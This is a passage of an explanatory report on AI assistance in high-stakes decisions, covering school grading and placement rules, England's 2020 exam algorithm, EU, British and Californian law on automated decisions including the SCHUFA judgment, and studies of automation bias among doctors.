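The National Education Association, the largest American teachers' union, adopted a policy in 2024 that AI analysis alone should never settle a high-stakes decision. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* goes further and forbids staff to use AI for grading, placement, promotion, graduation and "other decisions about students". Utah's rule is weaker than New York's. Utah Code's *Model artificial intelligence use policy* (2026) requires a policy that stops educators using generative AI to "independently" grade work or decide a student's placement, discipline,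 progression or eligibility for a programme. This is narrower than the ban on using AI to grade student work that Klein (2026) describes in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*. A teacher in Utah could apparently still ask AI for a suggested grade and approve it.

A teacher with 120 essays to mark may approve the software's suggested grades without checking them, as a judge with too many drafts to read might. It would be safer for the teacher to grade each essay before seeing the software's grade, then reread any essay where the two differ widely. This saves no time, but it could catch an essay that a tired teacher marked too harshly.

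The case for AI is stronger when it comments on drafts, because students can reject bad comments with little loss. In a review for Stanford University, Walker, Fesler and colleagues describe a trial in which teaching assistants who received AI suggestions gave nearly twice as much feedback, of higher quality, without spending more time. Their students' revisions scored higher, but the students did not do significantly better on a later test.

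### England's exam grades in 2020

When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, the British government cancelled that summer's exams in England. The exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to predict each student's grade and rank the students in each subject. For most A-levels, the exams that largely determine university places, an algorithm then set the grades mainly from the ranking and the school's past results, adjusted for how well the current students had done in earlier exams. The algorithm gave much more weight to teachers' predictions in very small classes, where the statistics were unreliable.

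Teachers therefore had only an advisory role, and the algorithm lowered about 39% of their A-level grades. If nobody at a school had recently earned the top grade, a brilliant student there was unlikely to get it, however highly her teachers rated her. Private school students were more likely to keep their teachers' grades because their classes were often small.

Students had very little power to contest the results. A school could appeal if it had submitted the wrong data or could show that its past results were a poor guide to the current year, but a student could not appeal directly or dispute her place in the ranking. She could complain to the school of bias or sit an exam in the autumn, by which time her university place would probably have gone to someone else. Ministers promised to let schools appeal using mock exam results, but Ofqual withdrew its rules for this the same day it published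 them. After protests, the government gave students their teachers' grade wherever it was higher.

The teachers' grades were not obviously more accurate. They raised the share of A-level grades at A or above from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%, which gave that year's students an advantage over everyone who later competed with them. Ofqual's algorithm kept the national totals credible, but it made individual students' grades depend on the results of earlier students at their school. A student whose school had submitted accurate data could not have fixed this by appealing. Ofqual has since told exam boards not to use AI as the only marker of a student's work.

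### Placement, suspension and expulsion

A wrong placement can produce results that seem to justify it. Suppose software puts a 12-year-old in the lower maths class because of one bad test. A year later she cannot do algebra, because nobody has taught her any, and her results appear to confirm the software's prediction. The same problem arose with the ventilator patients in the earlier example.

But teachers also misplace children. A large Florida school district used to rely on teachers and parents to nominate children for its gifted programme. When it began screening every child instead, many more poor, black and Hispanic children qualified, as David Card and Laura Giuliano reported in 2016. Schools could therefore let software nominate pupils for a higher class, but require a teacher to work with a pupil before moving her down. This resembles the laws that let insurers automate approvals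 of treatment but not refusals.

People who know the students can also add what the records leave out. Lee and colleagues cite a study of an advising programme at Georgia State University, where an algorithm helped staff choose which students to contact. About two thirds of advisers' interventions plausibly drew on information the algorithm did not have.

Some schools use software to scan pupils' messages for threats. It can find messages that no teacher would have seen, but it may also flag a boy who wrote "I'm going to kill him tomorrow" about a video game. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the US Supreme Court held that before even a short suspension, a public school must normally tell a student what he is accused of and, if he denies it, explain the evidence and hear his side. A head teacher who knows only that the software raised an alert cannot do this properly. The alert is a reason to read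 the whole conversation and talk to the boy, and the head should base any decision on the conversation and the boy's account.

### Accusations of cheating

Teachers who suspect that AI wrote a student's essay can run it through a detector, which estimates how likely that is. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100. A detector that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will flag 80 guilty students and 18 innocent ones, who make up nearly one in five of those flagged.

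Innocent students who are not native English speakers can face a much higher risk of being flagged. In *GPT Detectors Are Biased against Non-Native English Writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues ran 91 human-written essays from a test of English as a foreign language through seven detectors. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of the essays as AI-written. Newer detectors may do better, but a university would have to test them on its own students' writing to find out.

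It is also hard for a student to contest an AI detector's result. Plagiarism software shows the passage a student supposedly copied, so he can point out that he quoted it properly, but an AI detector may give only a percentage. His best defence is usually to produce his drafts or talk through his argument, and a teacher can ask for both without using a detector. A detector's score alone should never be enough to punish a student.

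Changing the exam works better than accusing students of cheating afterwards. *The education of an AI skeptic* (Deming, 2026) describes a course at Brown University that banned AI, where students averaged 96% on a take-home exam. After the professor announced that the final would be supervised and in person, many students dropped the course, and the average fell to 49%. A harder exam might explain some of the fall, but the fall suggests that cheating was common. The scores don't show which students cheated, but supervising the final made it unnecessary to identify them.

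### Houston's teachers and their scores

School districts have also used software to evaluate teachers. From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers with a "value-added" score from a company called SAS. SAS predicted pupils' test results from their earlier ones and attributed any difference between the predicted and actual results to the teacher. The district used low scores as a reason to end teachers' contracts.

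SAS kept its method secret, and an expert for the teachers could not reproduce the scores from the information available. A teacher could question a score, but neither she nor the district could check the calculation. Correcting a mistake was also difficult, because the district would have had to rerun the whole analysis, which could change other teachers' scores.

The local union and several teachers sued in 2014. In 2017, in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, a federal judge let their claim of unfair procedure go to trial because teachers had no meaningful way to find scoring errors that could lead to their dismissal. He rejected their argument that the scores were too unreliable for any rational employer to use. The district settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores that the teachers could not verify.

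A year before the Houston ruling, Eric Loomis lost much the same argument about a secret formula in Wisconsin. The Houston ruling is more convincing, but it concerned teachers' ability to check their scores and did not require people to make the decision. A published score could still be useful alongside lesson observations, since a head teacher may dislike a teacher whose pupils learn a lot.

### When AI does the student's thinking

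In all these decisions, a person can protect the student or teacher by checking the software's output. That doesn't work when students take the advice themselves. If AI writes a student's essay on the causes of the First World War, her teacher can grade it fairly and she can approve every sentence, but she has missed practice in deciding which causes mattered. Unlike experienced professionals, who may lose skills by relying on AI, she has not yet acquired them.

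In *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested how chatbots affected learning among nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students. During maths practice, students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than students without one, but in a later exam without AI they did 17% worse. Another group used a version that held back the answers and gave hints written with teachers' help. They did 127% better in practice and about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI, so this version largely prevented the harm but did not help students learn more.

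Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, drew a similar lesson in March from the 20 studies they considered strong enough to show cause and effect. They found more promise in tools that guide students' reasoning than in general chatbots. By November, Stanford's collection had grown to 1,686 papers on AI in education, and Walker and colleagues counted 52 that met this standard, or about 3%. The new studies make the lesson less tidy, as these examples from their review show:

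| Students | What the trial compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 770 Taiwanese high-school students over five months | An AI tutor with exercises chosen to suit each student, or the same tutor with exercises in a fixed order | Chosen exercises raised scores on an unaided exam by 0.15 standard deviations |
| 211 American undergraduates | AI or traditional resources for studying an unfamiliar topic | The AI group knew more immediately and a week later |
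| 199 American college students | AI feedback that gave answers and explanations at once, or hints first | Immediate answers led to higher test scores |
| 58 American high-school students | An AI-adapted textbook with quizzes and feedback, or an ordinary digital textbook | The AI group scored higher immediately and three to seven days later |
| 50 German student teachers | A chatbot or a spreadsheet for analysing physics data | No significant difference in learning, though chatbot users enjoyed it more |
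| 22 programmers at an American university | An AI coding assistant or a human partner | The AI helped during the task but not when they worked alone about a week later |

The gain in Taiwan would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th, a useful but modest improvement. The trial of immediate answers is more surprising because it shows that withholding the answer is not always better. A worked solution can teach a student who studies it and then tries another problem. How much she learns probably depends on whether she still has to think afterwards. In a trial with American middle-school pupils, adding an AI tutor to a maths programme produced a significant gain on the practised material only when pupils had to get three questions in a row right before moving on.

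Deming, an economist at Harvard, became more optimistic after reading 75 studies, most of them randomised trials. He classed 49 as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or null and 10 as negative. He could confirm that 14 of the studies had registered their plans in advance, and nine of these were positive, almost the same proportion as in the full set. He was therefore not worried that researchers had hidden bad results. But 14 studies are too few to settle this, since the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 87%. Another reason for caution is an audit, reported by Barshay (2026) in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, which found serious flaws in studies that combine the evidence on AI in education.

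Trials may also show AI at its best, because researchers often decide how students use it, whereas a teenager with an essay due in the morning decides alone. Riley (2026), in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, argues that teenagers are willingly automating their thinking and learning less as a result. Some evidence from ordinary use supports this. After ChatGPT appeared, students on an American maths platform spent less time on practice problems they could easily paste into a chatbot than on problems with graphs. In supervised tests, they also did worse on the kind they could paste.

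Teachers can also hand over too much of their thinking to AI. In a Turkish trial included in Stanford's review, secondary teachers with access to an AI tool used it mainly to generate teaching materials, which they accepted with little revision. Their students became less motivated and less confident, even though nobody had told them about the AI. Test scores did not change significantly overall, but they fell among students of the weaker teachers.

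### The bans in New York and Los Angeles

On 2 September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States announced that many of their students would stop using generative AI at school for a year. New York's ban runs from preschool to eighth grade (about age 13) and covers nearly 600,000 children. *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) quotes the mayor, Zohran Mamdani, saying that children need to "wrestle with tough problems on their own". The ban has exceptions for students who need AI because of a disability or because they are learning English. Up to 50,000 older students can use one of five approved tools, mostly for short periods. One, a writing program, is limited to 15 minutes a week.

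Los Angeles went further by including every grade, about 378,000 students according to Mills Rodrigo (2026) in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. Dale (2026), in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, reports that software now blocks generative AI on the district's student laptops and tablets.

These bans are an unusual kind of exclusion because they keep AI out of pupils' own work, whereas the rules on grading keep it out of decisions that adults make about pupils. New York still lets teachers use AI to plan lessons. The city also plans to review all its classroom technology and remove anything that is not essential to learning, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to keep the software, as Penn wanted.

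Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs Digital Promise, a nonprofit focused on technology and equity, told Klein that New York's ban looked like a "knee-jerk reaction". He expects richer children to learn to use AI at home while poorer children fall behind. His objection is serious if children at home use AI to explain things they don't understand, but if they use it to do their homework, the richer children may learn less than the poorer ones. Walker and colleagues found little evidence on whether AI widens or narrows such gaps.

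Deming objects that unenforceable bans punish honest students, who watch their classmates cheat and get better marks. This applies mainly to homework, because a district can block chatbots on its own laptops but not on a child's phone at home. Schools could respond by having pupils write more of their graded work in class. Deming also argues that a school that bans AI loses the chance to teach students to think first and ask the software afterwards. This argument is stronger against the Los Angeles ban, which includes 17-year-olds who will soon be using AI at work or university, than against keeping chatbots away from seven-year-olds.

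The bans also remove tools that might help. New York is switching off AI features in about 38 programs, and Klein reports that these include Amira Learning, which helps children learn to read. A tutor that listens to a child read and corrects her mistakes does not do the reading for her, so the worry that students will have AI write their essays is a weak reason to remove it.

Some parents and teachers, though, think New York has been too lenient. Kelly Clancy, who leads a parents' group in the city, complained that the pilots would make high-school students "guinea pigs for big tech". But the city needs a trial to find out which tools help, and it may learn very little from the year without one. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reports that officials have little hard data on how much AI the schools were using, so they will struggle to measure what the ban changed. If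 more high schools apply for the pilots than the city can accept, it could choose among them by lottery and then test students at every school that applied, without letting them use AI.

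## When does the law treat AI advice as a decision?

Most hospitals, courts and schools that use AI to assess people say that it only advises and that a member of staff decides. The law does not always accept this description. If a score counts as a decision, the institution may have to explain it, let the person it describes contest it, or stop using it. The person may have no right to challenge a score that counts as advice. European Union (EU), British and Californian law differ on when a score counts as a decision.

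### Article 22 and the word "solely"

One of the earliest rules of this kind, a French law of 1978, barred courts from assessing someone's behaviour solely by automated means (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). An EU directive extended the idea beyond courts in 1995, and since 2018 the rule has been in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

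Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them "similarly significantly". Losing a state benefit is a legal effect, and the automatic refusal of an online loan application is a similarly significant one. Although the article is worded as a right, EU judges read it as a ban that applies whether or not anyone complains.

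The ban has three exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to give their side, contest the result and have a human intervene. The rule is stricter for sensitive information, including health data. Software may use such data to make the decision only if the person explicitly consents or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest.

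European data protection authorities advised in 2017 that a decision counts as "solely" automated unless human involvement is meaningful. In their view, a bank that pays a clerk to click "confirm" on every refusal is still making solely automated decisions. If "solely" were read literally, the bank could get around the rule by saying that a human had taken part.

The timing of the review matters too. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €825 million over software that suspended drivers it flagged for suspected fraud or low ratings, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed these decisions first. A review a week after the suspension may restore the account, but the driver has already lost a week's fares. Uber said it would appeal.

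### The SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 is harder to apply when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. In one case, a lender refused a loan to a German woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. SCHUFA is a credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. OQ asked it to show her the data it held on her and to erase what she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it made no decisions itself, because its customers chose whom to lend to.

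The data protection regulator in the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and she went to court. The German judges asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) which act was the decision, the lender's refusal or SCHUFA's calculation. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the judges worked through the conditions of Article 22:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the judges read it broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay.
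2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically, so the calculation met this condition.
3. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The German court had found that when a consumer's score was too low, banks refused the loan "in almost all cases". The score therefore affected her significantly.

The CJEU concluded that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score from the credit agency SCHUFA, the agency has already made an automated decision by calculating it.

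At the second step, which is the important one, the judges looked only at how SCHUFA produced the score and ignored the bank's employee. The employee comes in at the third step, where the judges asked how much the score affected OQ. On this reasoning, a person at the end of the process can reduce the score's influence by giving real weight to something else, but can't make the score any less automated.

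The judges' main practical reason was that OQ would otherwise have been unable to get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have had to give her one, because it had not decided anything. The bank might have had to, but it could not have done so because it did not have the formula. Houston's teachers were in a similar position when their school district used scores that it could not check.

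The ruling made SCHUFA's scoring unlawful unless one of the exceptions applied. The German court doubted that Germany's statute was enough, since it regulated the use of scores and not their creation. In a later case, the CJEU held in February 2025 that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied to the person. According to Rijo, a company that claims a trade secret must now put the claim to a court or regulator instead of simply refusing to answer.

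Oddly, SCHUFA's legal position depends on what its customers do. Suppose it sells the same score to two banks. The first refuses everyone below a fixed limit, while the second calls low-scoring applicants and lends to a third of them. The score would be a decision when the first bank buys it and perhaps only advice when the second does, and SCHUFA may not know how either bank uses it. This is awkward for SCHUFA but makes sense from the applicant's point of view, since a low score doesn't harm her until somebody acts on it.

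### A triage score and an admissions score

Suppose an emergency department uses software to sort patients into five levels of urgency, based on their pulse, blood pressure, age and symptoms. A nurse can change the level, but does so for only 30 of every 1,000 patients. The software calculates the level automatically, even though the nurse takes the pulse. A patient at the fourth level may wait four hours, which is a significant effect if her condition is urgent. If a court applied the SCHUFA reasoning directly, it would probably treat the triage level as a decision.

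The score uses health data, which hospitals can normally use for treatment without explicit consent. But for an automated decision, the hospital would need either that consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. An unconscious patient cannot consent, and a man with chest pain who must tick a box before anyone sees him can hardly refuse freely. Unless a suitable law exists, the hospital would have to make sure that its nurses relied less on the score.

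The hospital could reply that SCHUFA was different because the CJEU was worried about a gap in protection where three parties were involved. The hospital both runs the software and treats the patient, so it could say that it can answer for both. This argument is reasonable, though the judges' broad reading of "decision" did not depend on the number of parties. The argument is much weaker if the supplier keeps the formula secret from the hospital, because the patient would then be as badly placed as OQ was.

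Suppose a university has 2,000 applicants for 80 places and lets software reject the lowest-scoring 1,500 before anyone reads their files. The software has plainly decided those 1,500 cases, however carefully a committee interviews the other 500 applicants. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* describes a program that a British medical school used in the 1980s to help sort applications, which had learned from past admissions to disadvantage women and people with an immigrant background. If such a program rejects applicants at the first stage, they never reach an interviewer who might treat them fairly.

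If officers read all 2,000 files with the score beside each one, the university will still reject 96% of applicants. "Almost all" low-scoring applicants will therefore fail even if every officer ignores the score, so the evidence that was enough against SCHUFA proves very little here. A court would need to know whether the scores changed who got in. The American admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues came closer to testing this and found no clear effect. A score used as it was in that experiment would probably count as advice.

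Schools would find it harder to justify automated decisions about younger pupils. The GDPR's preamble says that such decisions "should not concern a child". The preamble guides judges but does not bind them. It would still count against a city that let software alone choose each 11-year-old's secondary school.

### Britain's test of meaningful human involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics.

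The consequences of failing the test have changed more than the test itself. EU law forbids solely automated decisions with significant effects unless an exception applies. British law now generally allows them if the organisation tells people about the decision, lets them respond and contest it, and has a human intervene on request. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026) reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the privacy regulator, described this change as a move from a prohibition to a right of challenge.

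The older, stricter approach still applies mainly to sensitive data. A British university may therefore let software reject applicants on their exam results, as long as applicants can challenge the rejection, but a British hospital has much less freedom to let software triage patients. The stricter rule applies even when a decision is based only partly on sensitive data, so it would also cover an admissions score that took an applicant's disability into account.

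The police have a separate version of the rule, in the part of the Data Protection Act headed *Automated individual decision-making* (2018). It uses the same test of human involvement but covers only decisions with an adverse effect. It would apply if software automatically put a man on a list for closer supervision, but not if software took him off the list.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from March on automated decision-making (ADM), explains what makes a reviewer's involvement meaningful. The reviewer should understand how the system works and where it fails, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the result. They must review every person's case before the decision takes effect, so occasional checks are not enough. By that standard, the last stage of Utah's prescription programme would be solely automated for the roughly 90%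 of renewals that no physician checks.

People who design a system do not count as involved in its decisions, because they finish their work before any particular case arises. Nor do people who only enter the data. England's 2020 A-level algorithm would probably have failed this test. The exam regulator could have argued that teachers used judgement in ranking their classes and did not just enter data, but the teachers could not change the resulting grades.

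The ICO does not treat every automatic result as the system's decision. When a shop accepts only certain payment cards, the shop has made that choice and its till merely applies it. The hospital with the 15% limit for discharging patients could not make this argument, because although its managers chose the limit, the software evaluated each patient to determine whether she was above or below it.

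The draft's list of criteria omits how long a review should take. The insurance physician who confirms 400 refusals a day may be well trained and fully entitled to change any of them, but has no time to weigh the relevant data. A regulator would have to infer the lack of time from the workload. Some organisations do not realise that their reviews fall short. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026) describes research in which the regulator found that many employers were probably making solely automated decisions about job applicants, and that several did not know it or did not admit it.

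The British test also gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer for show, because people have the right to contest an automated decision only if no human was meaningfully involved. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Unequal Uncertainty* that a reviewer's formal presence may be enough in practice to remove that right, even if the reviewer almost always agrees with the software. The applicant would then get neither a considered human decision nor the right to challenge an automated one. The paper recommends that organisations record why a reviewer agreed or disagreed in each case. Discrimination law would still apply, but it helps only people who can show a disadvantage linked to a characteristic such as race or sex.

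It is still uncertain how strict the test will be. Ministers can define meaningful human involvement by regulation. Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* (2026) reports that separate regulations, in force since 12 May 2026, require the regulator to write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The Information Commission replaced the ICO as regulator on 30 September. In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising published on 13 November, the regulator still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming".

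### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 starts from what a system is for. Its strictest general duties apply to "high-risk" uses, and a system can be high-risk even if a person makes every decision. The listed uses include:

- In health, sorting emergency patients, assessing who is eligible for public healthcare, and pricing health insurance.
- In justice, helping a judge to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case, and helping the police to assess the risk that someone will offend.
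- In education, deciding admissions, evaluating what students have learned, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting cheating in tests.

AI in a medical device is also high-risk if the device needs an outside safety assessment before sale.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

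Neither article requires a person to make each decision. Under Article 14, a triage system could set every patient's place in the queue while a nurse watched and stepped in when something looked wrong, though the GDPR might still forbid this. Article 14 is mainly a rule about design, so a system with a prominent "override" button could satisfy it even in a hospital where nobody has time to press the button.

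Under Article 6(3), a listed system can be exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption covers narrow procedural tasks, preparatory work, improvements to work that a person has already finished, and checks for departures from earlier patterns of decisions. Software that translates documents for a court file could qualify as preparatory work. A program that flags where a teacher's finished grades depart from her usual pattern could qualify as a check.

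The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, so almost none of the scores in the earlier examples qualify. A triage score evaluates someone's health, an admissions score predicts performance and a reoffending score predicts behaviour, so all three are profiling. This limit is sensible because without it a supplier could say that its score merely prepared the file for a human decision, which is close to what SCHUFA argued.

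The limit helps less with summaries. If software condenses a witness statement and leaves out a broken streetlight, it has not obviously profiled anyone, but it may have changed the verdict. Its exemption depends on whether it materially influences the outcome, which the developer assesses first. The developer must document its reasons, but it has a commercial interest in finding its product harmless.

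Since February 2025, the Act has gone beyond requiring oversight and banned software that predicts, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. Software may still support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. Like Article 22, the ban depends on the word "solely", so a police force could try to avoid it by adding an equally superficial human assessment.

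Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until those duties apply, a patient in an EU emergency department can rely on the GDPR's limits on automated decisions but not on Article 14 of the AI Act.

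### California's narrower rule

California has adopted a test similar to the British one. Its privacy regulator completed the rules in 2025, and businesses must comply with the duties on automated decisions from 1 January 2027, according to Rijo. These duties cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making about matters such as loans, housing, jobs, education and healthcare. They do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

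An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, for example by producing a score that a reviewer used as a primary factor. That wording would have brought California close to the SCHUFA judgment, but the regulator dropped it before adopting the final rules. A business with a real reviewer therefore has no duties under this part of the law, however heavily the reviewer relies on the score. The rules also apply only to for-profit businesses, so they do not cover state universities or public hospitals.

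### Where the tests disagree

The two main tests in these laws are how strongly people rely on the output and how meaningfully they review it. SCHUFA unsuccessfully proposed a simpler test based on who acts last. The AI Act does not closely follow any of these tests, because its duties depend mostly on a system's purpose. The table applies the tests to a clerk who confirms each score within five seconds and to the triage nurse, assuming she is well trained and examines every patient for five minutes.

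| Test | Who uses it | The clerk confirms every score | The nurse examines everyone and keeps 970 of 1,000 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts last? | SCHUFA, in its unsuccessful defence | Human decision | Human decision |
| How strongly do people rely on the output? | CJEU, in the SCHUFA judgment | AI decision | Probably an AI decision |
| How real is the review? | Britain and California | AI decision | Human decision |

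A test based on who acts last would wrongly treat the clerk, who only signs, as the decision-maker. The nurse's case is harder. In the EU, her hospital might need a special law before it could use the score. In Britain, the same hospital could treat each result as her decision, and a patient who waited too long would have no right to contest it as an automated decision.

The figure of 970 can't settle who is right, because it doesn't show what the nurse would have done without the score. Suppose she writes down her own urgency level for each patient before she looks at the screen. If her level matches the software's for 950 patients, she changes her mind about 20 of the other 50 and overrides the software for 30, so the score has affected 2% of her patients. If her level matches for only 600, she changes her mind about 370 of the other 400 and still overrides 30, so the score has set the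 waiting time of more than a third of her patients.

Even the second nurse may be reviewing properly. If the software has a better record than she does, she could examine each patient, notice when the score differs from her own view, and still have good reason to accept it every time. The two tests would still give different results for her, because they measure different things. A human has considered her patients' cases, so they have less need of a right to demand human review. But the score determined how long many of them waited, so they have as much reason as OQ to ask how it worked.

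The law could therefore separate these rights and give patients an explanation whenever a score strongly affects the outcome, even if a person reviewed the score carefully. Article 86 of the AI Act moves in this direction by entitling people to an explanation of the part that a listed high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects them, even if a human made the decision.

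## Do people who see AI advice still judge for themselves?

To find out whether someone like the triage nurse still judges for herself, researchers need to know what she would have decided without the software. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, describes a strict way to measure automation bias. It counts only cases in which a person first judged correctly and then switched to the software's wrong answer. It excludes cases in which the pathologist was already wrong before seeing that answer, because the software did not mislead them.

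Many experiments measure this more loosely, by comparing people who receive wrong advice with people who receive right advice or none. Some also count how often people reject right advice. Someone with good judgement has to avoid both following wrong advice and rejecting right advice, so ignoring the software doesn't prove good judgement.

### How advice changes a judgement

Advice can affect people before they have weighed any evidence. One way is through anchoring, in which an available number pulls a person's judgement towards it. Critics of COMPAS expected this to affect judges. In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack had German legal professionals roll dice, loaded to total either three or nine, before sentencing a fictional shoplifter. Those who rolled nine gave about eight months on average, and those who rolled three gave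 about five, although they all knew that dice have nothing to do with guilt. A risk score has some bearing on the case, so a judge has less reason to try to ignore it.

Radiologists can also be swayed by wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Beside each scan they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to win the radiologists' trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Real systems make far fewer mistakes than this invented one, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings, so the size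 of the effect in a working clinic is unknown.

Prompts also affect where people look. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI marks on the images. Of the cancers the AI had missed, the typical reader caught 71% alone and 39% with the AI. The readers may have taken an unmarked scan as a sign that there was nothing to find. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately chosen cases with many AI errors. But it shows a gap in any rule that relies on people overriding the software, because when the software misses a cancer, the reader has no suggestion to override.

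A confident answer may also stop people from looking for other answers. Suppose a patient has chest pain and a chatbot lists a heart attack, acid reflux and a strained muscle. The doctor may choose carefully among the three and never think of a torn aorta. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that the convenience of chatbots may lead trainees to come up with fewer possible diagnoses of their own. This risk is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin because much of it comes from opinion pieces and surveys.

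A doctor who disagrees with the software may still follow it, for fear of being blamed more for wrongly overriding it than for wrongly following it. According to an opinion article that Sánchez cites, the body that handles negligence claims against England's health service has already received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

Effort, as well as blame, affects whether people correct AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they already thought well of AI. An insurer could create the same problem with a form that lets a physician agree in one click but requires a paragraph to disagree. This is a good argument for Berz's proposal that doctors record their reasons for accepting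 the software's output as well as for rejecting it.

People are also influenced by advice from other people. In one experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. Doctors without the software would therefore still be open to influence from senior colleagues' advice.

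### Trained doctors and planted errors

Doctors might resist bad advice if they understood how AI fails and could choose whether to consult it. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

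Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual medical sources. The researchers randomly chose 22 doctors to receive the recommendations unaltered. The other 22 received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each doctor was in then marked the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps proposed.

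Doctors given unaltered AI recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those given recommendations that included errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 8 to 20. The first group ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second. The recommendations were optional, but about 70% of participants used them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

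The averages understate the gap in the cases with errors, because half of the second group's recommendations were sound. If the errors did not affect performance in the three cases with sound recommendations, the overall gap of 11.6 points implies a gap of about 23 points in the other three.

Some of that gap comes from the help the first group received rather than from automation bias. The first group got good advice on the three cases where the second group got bad advice, and the trial had no group of doctors working without AI to compare them with. If doctors on their own would have scored 75% on those three cases, while the first group scored 85% and the second 62%, then 10 of the 23 points would be help that the second group missed, and only 13 would be harm done by the bad advice. The real split is unknown, so the trial is better evidence that doctors used the bad advice than of how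 much it lowered their scores.

Sánchez points out that every participant had taken the course, so the trial could not compare them with untrained doctors. Twenty hours of teaching did not make these doctors immune, but untrained doctors might have done even worse. More specific help may improve on a course alone. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial with 72 AI-trained physicians. Those who also saw cues about how accurate the recommendations were likely to be scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not.

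### Biased predictions with explanations

Another common proposal is to have the software explain its advice so that doctors can spot bad reasoning. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in 2023 with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Malcom and Smith describe the study for the university in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

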